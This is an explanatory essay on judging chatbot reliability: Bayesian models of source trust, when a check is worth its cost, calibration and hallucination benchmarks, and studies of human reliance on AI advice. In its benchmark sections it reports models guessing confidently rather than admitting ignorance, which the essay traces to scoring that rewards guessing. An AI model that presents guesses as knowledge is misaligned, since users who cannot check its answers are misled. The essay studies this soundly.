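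A second expert can add to the first expert's word by reaching the conclusion independently, as when two laboratories run separate experiments, or by hearing the first expert's reasons and looking for mistakes in them. A pharmacist who checks a chatbot's answer against what she knows about verapamil adds something even though she started from that answer.

John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may assume experts are independent until they learn otherwise. Goldman rejected this, because people in the same field often share influences even if they have never influenced each other. His reply applies well to chatbots, because different companies' models are trained on much of the same text even if they never interact. Benchmark tests can measure how often these models make the same mistakes.

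*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) turns this into a rule for counting reports. Only original pieces of evidence count, so ten web pages that repeat one drug label count as one. The rule is hard for a patient to follow because web pages often don't cite their sources.

How much a crowd should count against an expert also depends on how independent its members' opinions are. Hornikx, Harris and Boekema used Bayes' rule in *How many laypeople holding a popular opinion are needed* to calculate how many laypeople it takes to counter one expert. For example, if the expert is right 90% of the time and each layperson 60%, the expert has a likelihood ratio of 9 and each layperson 1.5, so six laypeople who independently agree outweigh the expert. But any number of laypeople who got their opinion from the same online post count as only one.

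In Bovens and Hartmann's model, an unreliable source guesses afresh each time it is asked, so a repeated answer is some evidence that it isn't guessing. A second "no interaction" from the same source would raise the patient's probability from 79% to 88%. Hartmann and Bovens (2001) found that two reports from one instrument can support a claim more than reports from two independent instruments when the instrument is probably unreliable and rarely gives a positive report by chance. With *r* = 0.1 and *a* = 0.1, two affirmations from one source would raise the patient's probability from 30% to 84%, while one each from two independent sources would raise it only to 66%.

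This part of the model doesn't fit chatbots well, because they often repeat a mistake instead of making a new guess, as they did in Kousar and colleagues' test.

### Turning Walton's questions into a network

Bovens and Hartmann present their model as a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which facts directly influence others. In the simplest version, the truth of the claim and the reliability of the source both influence what the source reports. Several of Walton's questions correspond to parts of such a network. Expertise and field affect *r*, while bias affects *a*. The consistency question concerns additional sources and how independent they are.

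Probability models can also cover the opinion question, which includes whether the claim follows from what the source said. Bovens and Hartmann allow for a source that reports something related to the claim rather than the claim itself. Suppose the claim has a 50% chance of being true, the source has a 50% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable source guesses, saying yes half the time. A direct report of the claim raises its probability to 75%. If the source instead reports a fact that holds 75% of the time when the claim is true and 25% when it is false, the claim's probability rises only to 62.5%.

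In *The Appeal to Expert Opinion* (2016), Harris, Hahn and colleagues built a network for Walton's scheme with separate variables for the expert's expertise and trustworthiness. In models of this type, expertise determines whether the source's beliefs are accurate, and trustworthiness determines whether the source reports them honestly. Harris and colleagues then tested in two experiments whether people judge appeals to experts as the network predicts. Participants read dialogues in which one character cited an expert, and rated from 0 to 100 how convinced another character should be.

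The ratings broadly matched the predictions. Young and de-Wit (2025), in *The Bias-and-Expertise Model*, report that the network accounted for 85–90% of the variation between the average ratings in different conditions. The match was less close when another character disagreed with the expert's advice. Harris and colleagues also improved the match somewhat by adjusting some of the network's numbers to fit the ratings.

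*Trump supported it?!* (Madsen, 2016) removed that help. In the summer of 2015, 252 Americans rated the trustworthiness and expertise of five presidential candidates. They also estimated how likely an honest expert, a dishonest expert and so on would be to support a good or a bad policy. They then read that a candidate had supported or attacked an unnamed policy, and judged how likely the policy was to be good.

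With a starting probability of 50% and the average ratings for Donald Trump, Madsen's equation gives a 31% chance that a policy he supports is good. The participants' average answer was also 31%. Across the ten combinations of candidate and position, the model explained 82% of the variation in the average answers.

Ten averages aren't a very demanding test. The model did worse with individuals, explaining 46% of the variation when a candidate supported the policy and 32% when a candidate attacked it. In a second study, 511 people heard from Jeb Bush and Bernie Sanders in turn. Participants often gave more weight to the candidate they heard last, particularly if it was Sanders, although the order should make no difference under Bayes' rule.

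Young and de-Wit think that these networks leave out the most important thing about political sources, which is their bias. Suppose that a politician keeps praising her party's failed policies. If the next policy succeeds, people expect her to praise that one too, because she is biased. A listener who treated her as unreliable or dishonest instead should expect her to criticise it. Young and de-Wit therefore add a variable for how biased a source is and another for the direction of the bias. Their network explains why praise for a policy is more convincing when it comes from an opponent, and why a warning about a drug is more convincing when it comes from a scientist at the company that makes it.

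These experiments show that people combine their beliefs about a source in roughly the right way, but not that those beliefs are accurate. Someone who mistakes a quack for an honest expert will trust the quack's claims too much, even if they apply Bayes' rule correctly.

Pei and Chin (2022), in *Towards an empirically informed normative Bayesian scheme-based account of argument*, try to improve these starting beliefs. They rewrite Walton's questions to reflect research on when experts perform well, and put the new questions into a network. Experts do better, for example, in fields with stable patterns they can learn. Astronomers can predict the return of Halley's Comet decades ahead, while the political experts Tetlock studied did little better than chance. The network is no longer built on the assumption that an expert's word counts as evidence in every field, which deals with much of Mizrahi's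 complaint about Walton.

### When a check is worth its cost

After one answer from the chatbot, the patient still has a 21% chance of being wrong. Whether to call a pharmacist also depends on how much harm an error would do and how much trouble the call would be.

Suppose for now that a check always catches an error in time. Someone who skips the check expects to lose the chance of error multiplied by the cost of an error. Someone who checks pays only for the check. So checking pays when:

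chance of error × cost of an error > cost of the check

If taking both drugs when they interact does an average of $2,000 in harm, relying on the chatbot carries an expected loss of about $412. A call that takes $5 worth of the patient's time is therefore well worth making. The call would be worth making even after a second, independent source had agreed, because the remaining 3% chance of error would still mean an expected loss of about $56. If the question were about a vitamin and an error would do only $10 in harm, the expected loss would be about $2 and the patient could reasonably skip the call.

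Real checks miss some errors, so the left side of the rule must also be multiplied by the share of errors the check catches. A pharmacist who catches 90% of them reduces the patient's $412 risk by about $371. Asking the same chatbot again costs almost nothing, but if it repeats its mistakes, almost all of that risk remains, so the patient should still call the pharmacist. False alarms also reduce a check's value, since a mistaken warning can lead a patient to skip a needed medicine.

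The value of a check also depends on which errors it can catch. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) analyses chains of AI systems, in which a check on the input catches only errors from earlier in the chain. For example, suppose that a chatbot misreads web pages 20% of the time and that 5% of the pages are wrong. Checking that the page is correct catches only the less common error. The patient would do better to open the page and see whether it supports the answer.

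A check is worth making only if it could change a decision. If the patient has already decided not to take Paxlovid, whether the chatbot was right doesn't affect the patient's safety. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) applies this idea to models in safety-critical engineering by comparing the expected cost of acting now with that of acting after more testing. Testing was worth most when the options had nearly equal expected costs, because a little more information could then change which was best. The value of perfect information is the most any test can be worth, so a test that costs more is never worthwhile.

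Language models don't always follow the rule. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) gave seven models the chance to test a collaborator before relying on it. Skipping the test was the better choice in 32 of 74 scenarios. In one of these, testing carried a penalty of 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, but six of the seven models tested anyway. When health is at stake, checking too much usually does less harm than checking too little, but a system that makes thousands of decisions a day would incur the penalty for unnecessary checks each time.

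### When nobody knows the reliability

All of these results depend on *r*, which patients rarely know. With the same 30% starting point and *a* = 0.5, an *r* of 0.5 gives a final probability of 56%, while an *r* of 0.95 gives 94%. A patient who doesn't know which value is right could justify almost any level of trust. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian approach doesn't determine how reliable a source is to begin with.

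*One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) studies how people respond to AI labels on news stories. It compares participants with hypothetical people who know both their own accuracy and the AI system's. Those people would have followed the AI every time, but the participants followed it only some of the time.

A patient can often manage without knowing *r* exactly, because only its average matters for a single answer. Someone who thinks that *r* is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3 should calculate as if it were 0.6, which gives a final probability of 63%. The average can come from a test. If a person starts by treating every level of accuracy as equally likely, the best estimate after a test is the number of right answers plus one, divided by the number of questions plus two. A source that gets 9 out of 10 right should count as 83% accurate, and one that gets 90 out of 100 right as 89%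 accurate. The estimate is lower after the shorter test because luck could have played a larger part in the score.

*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) first assumes that the AI system's accuracy is known, then notes that in practice researchers have to estimate it from cases that people have checked. A hospital can make that estimate from a few hundred checked prescriptions, but a patient has to rely on published results.

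In *Track Records*, Huang warns that complete records can mislead a community even when everyone can see them. In Huang's simulation, scientists estimate how often a coin lands heads, using their own tosses and the opinions of colleagues with the best records. They settle too early on the views of a few people, so the community ends up less accurate than one whose members use only their own tosses, and worse at recognising its real experts. This is a good reason to keep sources independent while testing them, but not to ignore a test in which a chatbot answers questions on its own and researchers mark the results.

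Applying the checking rule requires even less information. If an error could lead to a $2,000 loss, a $5 call to the pharmacist is worth making whenever the chance of error is above 0.25%. The patient can't tell whether this chatbot is wrong about drug pairs 5% or 20% of the time, but should call in either case.

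## Benchmark tests of how accurate and well calibrated models are

A benchmark tests many models on the same set of questions with known answers. It can provide the reliability figure that the patient on verapamil lacked, at least for questions like those in the test. Most benchmarks measure only accuracy, but some also measure whether a model is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong.

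### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions, states 90% confidence each time, and gets 70 right. Its accuracy is 70%. Its calibration is poor, because its confidence is 20 percentage points too high. It also has no discrimination, meaning its confidence is no higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

A second chatbot gets the same 70 right but always gives its confidence as 70%. It is perfectly calibrated, yet the patient still can't tell which 30 answers are wrong. A third gives 90% confidence on 60 questions, of which it gets 54 right, and 40% on the other 40, of which it gets 16 right. It is perfectly calibrated too, and a patient who checks only the 40 low-confidence answers will find 24 of the 30 mistakes.

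The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers group answers with similar stated confidence. In each group, they find the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that are right, then they average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The first chatbot's answers form only one group, so its ECE is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. ECE can change with the width of the groups, which is one reason *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on the Brier score instead.

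The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. Each of the first chatbot's 70 right answers adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each of its 30 wrong answers adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 25, so its Brier score is 25/100 = 0.25.

Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

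| Stated confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90% | 70% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Always 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 50% |
| 90% on 60 answers, 40% on 40 | 70% | 0 | 0.15 | 79% |

Exaggerating confidence never improves a model's expected Brier score. If an answer has a chance *q* of being right and the model's stated confidence is *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on *p*, and it is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The second term depends only on *q*, so one model can score better than another just because it is more accurate.

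### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

In May 2025, researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to ask why models guess instead of answering "I don't know".

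Part of their answer is a proof that text prediction can produce false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true. Anyone can use a model that generates statements to sort valid statements from invalid ones, by checking how probable the model makes each one. The model's rate of false statements must then be at least roughly twice its error rate at sorting. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model trained only on text prediction should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

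Later training could teach the model to decline such questions. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage this, because most of them give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a chance *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p*, which is higher than the zero for "I don't know" even when *p* is 1 in 365. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one could give partial credit. Developers who want their models to rank highly therefore have a reason to train them to guess.

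Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs *k* points, the expected score for answering is:

*p* − (1 − *p*)*k*

Suppose the people who run the test want answers only when *p*, the chance of being right, is above some threshold *t*. They should choose the penalty for a wrong answer, *k*, so that answering and declining have the same expected score when *p* = *t*. Solving *t* − (1 − *t*)*k* = 0 gives *k* = *t*/(1 − *t*). Answering then has a positive expected score when *p* is above *t* and a negative one when it is below. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point, 75% needs 3, and 90% needs 9. Kalai and colleagues print 2 for the 75% threshold by mistake. They want every test to state its threshold in the instructions so that a model can adapt to it.

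The mathematics shows that the usual scoring rewards guessing, but it doesn't show how much of today's guessing comes from benchmarks. Human raters who prefer a full answer to an admission of ignorance could have the same effect. Announcing a threshold also doesn't guarantee that a model will apply it, since the model may decline some questions without following the stated rule. The title of *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) draws this distinction.

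Rankings have been slow to change. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that leaderboards can't distinguish a model that is 85% accurate and declines 5% of questions from one that is 85% accurate and declines 40%. At least one prominent leaderboard now can. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company's overall index gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on a set of factual questions and 5% to not guessing on them. If a model answers half of these questions correctly, answers a quarter incorrectly and declines the other quarter, one more guess would raise its expected index score only if the guess had more than roughly a two-thirds chance of being right.

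### What models of 2026 do when they don't know

AA-Omniscience is a set of 3,000 private factual questions on a broad range of topics. Models answer in their own words, without searching the web. The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so a model can lower it by declining to answer.

GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, had the second-highest accuracy, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). But Astra's hallucination rate was 59%. Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 4.2%, the lowest of any model that got at least 45% of the questions right.

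It is easy to misread these rates as the share of all answers that are wrong. Since Gemini 4 Carbon got at least 45% of the questions right, it gave wrong answers to at most 2.3% of them. To see what the rates mean for a user, suppose that two models each get 500 of 1,000 questions right:

| Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of given answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
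| 59% | 500 | 295 | 205 | 63% |
| 4.2% | 500 | 21 | 479 | 96% |

The two models are equally accurate, but an answer from the second is far more believable. The first is more helpful to someone who wants a lead to follow up, because its guesses may include useful near misses, but the second is clearly better for a patient taking a heart drug.

Rates differed just as widely earlier in the year. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) lists 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 28% for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. These differences suggest that guessing depends a good deal on how developers train their models, which fits Kalai and colleagues' argument.

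Models can also express doubt by stating a low confidence. In ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Some answers were almost impossible to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five models did worse. The best were Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both at 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question.

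Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of its answers right. Had it stated 82.7% confidence every time, its Brier score would have been about 0.143. Its actual score was better, so its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent. This was easier than usual because the test included a category of questions that a model could recognise as unknowable. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, and nearly all of its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or above 80%.

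ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model isn't the best calibrated, but their top two scores are identical to three decimal places. Better evidence comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives figures from May 2026 in which Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model listed, at 46%, with a calibration error of 51%. GPT-5.4 Pro was slightly less accurate, at 44%, but its calibration error was only 38%. When the exam first appeared, most models had errors above 70%.

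Even 38% is a large error, but hard exams can exaggerate overconfidence. A perfectly calibrated model might answer 100 questions with 90% confidence and get 90 right. On a test made up of only the 10 it missed, it would look 90% confident and always wrong. Humanity's Last Exam excluded questions that leading models of the time could answer. Newer models weren't used to filter the questions, but they may share some of the older models' mistakes.

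### Humanity's First Exam

Hard questions also don't show how often a model fails at something simple. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 544 questions that people can answer without expertise. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in front have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variations that require the same skill. People who tried the originals got 90.8% right, typically in about a minute.

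Kelly and colleagues at Google gave each question to 18 models six times, without web search or other tools. The usual score is the chance that a single try is right. Their stricter score is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on the stricter score. Claude Fable 5.2, which the table includes for comparison, came ninth.

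| Model | One try | Same question right four times | Whole family right four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |

A patient with one question should care about the first column. If they misread the 86% average as meaning that 14% of answers are wrong, they would trust these models too little on simple questions. Someone who wants to automate a job should care about the last column. For example, a clinic that uses a model to read every incoming form needs it to succeed each time, even when the form's layout changes slightly.

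GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes cluster on a few questions. It gets 16 answers in a row right 92.4% of the time, compared with the roughly 70% expected if its mistakes fell at random. The first two columns also show this clustering, since when the model gets a question right once, it almost always gets it right four times. Asking it the same question again would therefore reveal very few of its mistakes.

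A patient asking about a drug would do better to type its name than to upload a photograph of the box, because models are less accurate on questions with pictures. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, most often by misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. The nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the strict measure on families of text-only questions, compared with 64% to 89% on those with pictures. More reasoning also helped much less with pictures. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, its strict score fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 on vision tasks.

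People can't easily tell which questions a model will get wrong, because a question that looks easy to them may be difficult for the model. People had the most trouble with logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and little trouble with counting objects, one of the tasks on which the models were least accurate.

Kelly and colleagues chose the questions to expose failures, keeping an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The best models' single-try accuracy on ordinary simple questions is therefore probably higher than 96% to 98%. An older Gemini model marked the answers, but there is little sign that it favoured Google's models. A later audit found that only about 3% of the answers marked wrong might have been acceptable, and OpenAI's models took the top two places.

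### Which signals track the truth

A user can check a chatbot's answer by asking how confident it is, asking a second chatbot, repeating the question or looking for doubt in the wording. These methods are listed from most to least supported by the evidence. The ranking is a judgement, because most of the evidence comes from separate tests of different models.

**Stated confidence** is the most useful signal, provided that the model has done well in a calibration test. In the best models on ConfidenceBench, answers given with higher confidence were more often right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) is less encouraging about confidence but reports a good result for abstention. Four reasoning models answered four sets of questions and could then abstain in a second round. In all 16 combinations, they abstained more often on questions they had first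 got wrong. So it makes sense to tell a chatbot that it may decline to answer, as well as to ask for its confidence as a percentage.

A low percentage should usually worry the patient more than a high one should reassure them, because overconfident models also give high percentages for many of their wrong answers. Training can also make a model's confidence less reliable. Kalai and colleagues reproduce charts showing that the probabilities GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice answers were well calibrated after it was trained to predict text, but much less so after it was trained on feedback.

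**Agreement between models** is much weaker evidence than it would be if their mistakes were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. In one of its two large sets of test results, every pair chose the same wrong answer more often than the 12.7% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors.

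*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same problem in a legal test. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Shared errors don't fully explain this gap, since the weaker models could also outvote the best one. The multiple-choice format may also make models agree on errors more often, because they are all given the same tempting wrong option.

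Some invented numbers show how much agreement is still worth. Suppose that two chatbots are each right 90% of the time, and that the second is also wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong. When both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Out of 1,000 questions:

- Both are right on 850.
- They give the same wrong answer on about 44.
- They disagree on about 106, and the first chatbot is right on 50 of these.

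If a second chatbot agrees with the first, the chance that the first is right rises from 90% to 95%. It would rise to about 99% if their mistakes were independent. If the second chatbot disagrees, the chance falls to 47%, so the patient learns much more from disagreement than from agreement.

**Repeated sampling** means asking the same model the same question several times. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students had collected by asking three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each question 50 times. Answers that a model repeated more often were more likely to be right, but the relationship was weak. On a test of graduate-level science, the full GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, and 48% of those repeated answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and has no separate reasoning stage, so current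 models would make fewer mistakes, but GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Humanity's First Exam suggest that their mistakes can be even more repeatable.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly is best at exposing guesses when the model has no relevant information and many possible answers to choose from. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai, which showed that it was guessing. But when Kalai and colleagues asked it ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it always answered 2 or 3, although there is only one.

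Ding also compared repetition with stated confidence on 50 of the science questions, using a smaller version of GPT-4.1. Repetition correlated slightly more strongly with correctness (0.31 against 0.21), but the sample was too small to show which was better, and only 39 of the stated confidences were usable. This is the main evidence against ranking stated confidence first. That ranking is based on newer models, whose best stated confidences are informative and whose answers vary less from one try to the next.

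Changing the question may reveal more errors than repeating it. In Humanity's First Exam, when one of the 12 best models failed any question in a family of four, it usually failed only one. Different models tended to fail the same question, and in one family 15 of the 18 models failed the same variation. A patient who asks two chatbots should therefore also vary the wording, such as by asking what verapamil interacts with and then what Paxlovid interacts with. This advice is tentative because the exam's variations often changed the right answer as well as the wording.

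Kelly and colleagues used a model to check wrong answers for hedging, meaning some doubt or an alternative answer. It detected hedging in 39% of the failures they examined from Anthropic's models, 14% from Google's and 7% from OpenAI's. A second model detected less hedging but ranked the companies in the same order. A confident tone is therefore common in wrong answers, especially from OpenAI's models. Nobody labelled the right answers, so these figures don't show whether any company's models hedge more when they are wrong.

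The content of a model's explanation can reveal more than its tone. Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases in which models, mostly small ones, made a mistake while carrying out a simple text procedure. In 42 of them, the model worked out the right result step by step but then wrote a different final answer, a mistake that a careful reader could have caught.

### What a benchmark can't show about one question

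A benchmark may test a model at a setting that the user doesn't have. Kelly and colleagues ran GPT-6.2 Astra at very high reasoning effort for its main result. At low effort, its error rate on a single try rose from 2.2% to 5.1%, and its strict score fell from 92.4% to 74.3%. A patient who uses a chatbot app may not know which effort setting it uses. The app may also search the web, which the test didn't allow.

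Most benchmarks use questions with short answers that are easy to mark, but real tasks often have no such answer. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that also runs benchmarks. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that rank highest on its own index of AI capabilities. A patient's question about combining two drugs can also be open-ended, because the right advice may depend on the dose, the patient's kidneys and whether the patient can safely pause one drug for a few days.

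Averages also hide differences between types of questions. Suppose a chatbot answers 950 of 1,000 drug questions correctly. It might have gotten 882 of 900 questions about familiar drugs right (98%), but only 68 of 100 about new ones. A patient who asks about a new drug would then have a 68% chance of getting a correct answer, even though the published score is 95%.

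## Experiments on how people use AI advice

A benchmark score measures how well a model performs alone. The patient on verapamil still has to read the chatbot's answer, decide whether to believe it and act on it, and can go wrong at any of these steps even if the answer is right. Researchers measure how often this happens by giving people advice and checking whether their decisions match the right answer.

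### Answer, see the advice, answer again

In the standard experiment, participants answer a question alone, see the AI's advice, and then give a final answer. The researchers know which answer is right, so they can distinguish two errors, following wrong advice and rejecting right advice.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, ran this experiment with 46 physicians in dermatology, who made 736 decisions about multiple-choice questions. Their adviser was CORA, a language model that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw its answers. The published figures imply this breakdown of the first answers:

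| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first | 473 | 48 |
| Physician wrong at first | 171 | 44 |

Reliance can be measured in two of these cells. When physicians were wrong and CORA was right, they switched to the right answer in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%). When physicians were right and CORA was wrong, they kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases (64.6%). Perfectly appropriate reliance would make both figures 100%. A physician who always copied CORA would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

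The two error rates were almost equal, but the physicians rejected correct advice 61 times and accepted wrong advice 17 times, because they had far more chances to make the first error. Using their own judgment, they were right 82.6% of the time. Copying every answer would have raised that to 87.5%, and always knowing whether to believe the advice or themselves would have raised it to 94%.

Raz's track-record argument applies here because CORA was more accurate than the physicians. It doesn't follow that they should copy CORA in a clinic, where a physician can see and ask about things that a written exam question leaves out.

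### People who trust advice too little

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. In 2019, however, Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported that people preferred algorithms to human judgment. People's preference seems to depend on the task and on how capable they think the system is.

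People also underuse advice from other people. According to a 2006 review by Silvia Bonaccio and Reeshad Dalal, people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate, even when moving halfway would be more accurate.

*AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (University of Milano-Bicocca, 2026) describes a study in which Joshua Zonca and colleagues had 89 participants work with seven artificial advisers. Some advisers were better than the participant and some worse, and they differed in how confident they sounded. Participants gave their own judgment too much weight, even when the researchers told them how good they and the adviser were. Participants' results fell furthest short of the best possible when they worked with the best advisers.

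The researchers compare this to telling yourself a little too often that the adviser knows more on average, "but not in this particular case".

### Advice that researchers made wrong

Other experiments deliberately include wrong advice. Shaw and Nave report three in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, with 1,372 participants in all. The questions came from a test in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

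In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer on some questions and the tempting wrong one on others. People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with ChatGPT got 71.0% right when it was instructed to be right and 31.5% when it was instructed to be wrong. They consulted it on only about half of the questions. When they did, they adopted 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, so they were only slightly able to tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

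Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". Yet ChatGPT was right about half the time, so its users averaged about 51% correct, a little better than people working alone. If people used it the same way whatever its accuracy, access to it would help on average if it were right on more than about 36% of the questions. The worse problem is that users' confidence rose by about twice as much as their accuracy, averaging 77.0% compared with 65.3% for people working alone.

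Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured whether people would admit that they didn't know an answer, which Shaw and Nave hadn't measured. In five experiments with 3,132 people, each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline any of them. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, so that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always answer incorrectly.

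In the first experiment, half of the participants could ask the live model the questions. In experiments 2 to 4, participants who asked for advice saw answers the model had given earlier. Some participants in these three experiments also earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the model's earlier answers appeared without anyone asking.

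| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | | |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | | |
| 2, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With AI available, people almost stopped saying "I don't know". They answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some right answers they would have given on their own. In experiment 2, when no money was at stake, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

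Money made people somewhat more careful. In experiment 3, it reduced the average number of requests for advice from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken money's effect on how often people declined, but the effect was about the same with or without it. People were still not nearly careful enough. Under the payment rule, the average participant in experiment 3 would have lost about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it.

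Participants who followed the advice may have been sensibly delegating to a tool they thought was reliable. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that they can't have been, because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Someone who has found chatbots reliable on other questions about films has some reason to believe one about a football kit. The participants failed to notice that a model trained on text is likely to be weak on details that nobody writes about, but few users know enough about how models work to think of that.

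Because the questions were engineered, the accuracy figures also apply only to a chatbot that is nearly always wrong, and people get wrong answers less often in everyday use. Newer models such as GPT-5.5 often got the same questions right, except for the hardest one, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. Nobody has yet tested whether advice that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers as much. If it does, the change would mostly be an improvement, because people would usually be giving right answers instead.

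### What makes an answer believable

A user who can't check an answer has to judge it by how it reads. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works with 301 people and three models, including GPT-3.5. Participants read a question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer.

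The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 75% to 78%, where guessing gives 50%. The readers' estimates scored only 59% to 60%. The models' internal confidence therefore held useful information about which answers to doubt, but the explanations conveyed little of it to the readers.

Participants also had more confidence in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least in answers with no explanation. But the long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A patient who finds a chatbot's answer more convincing because it has three paragraphs about liver enzymes is probably making this mistake.

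On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer after reading the model's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time, so they would have done slightly better by never overriding it. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and current models would get far more of them right.

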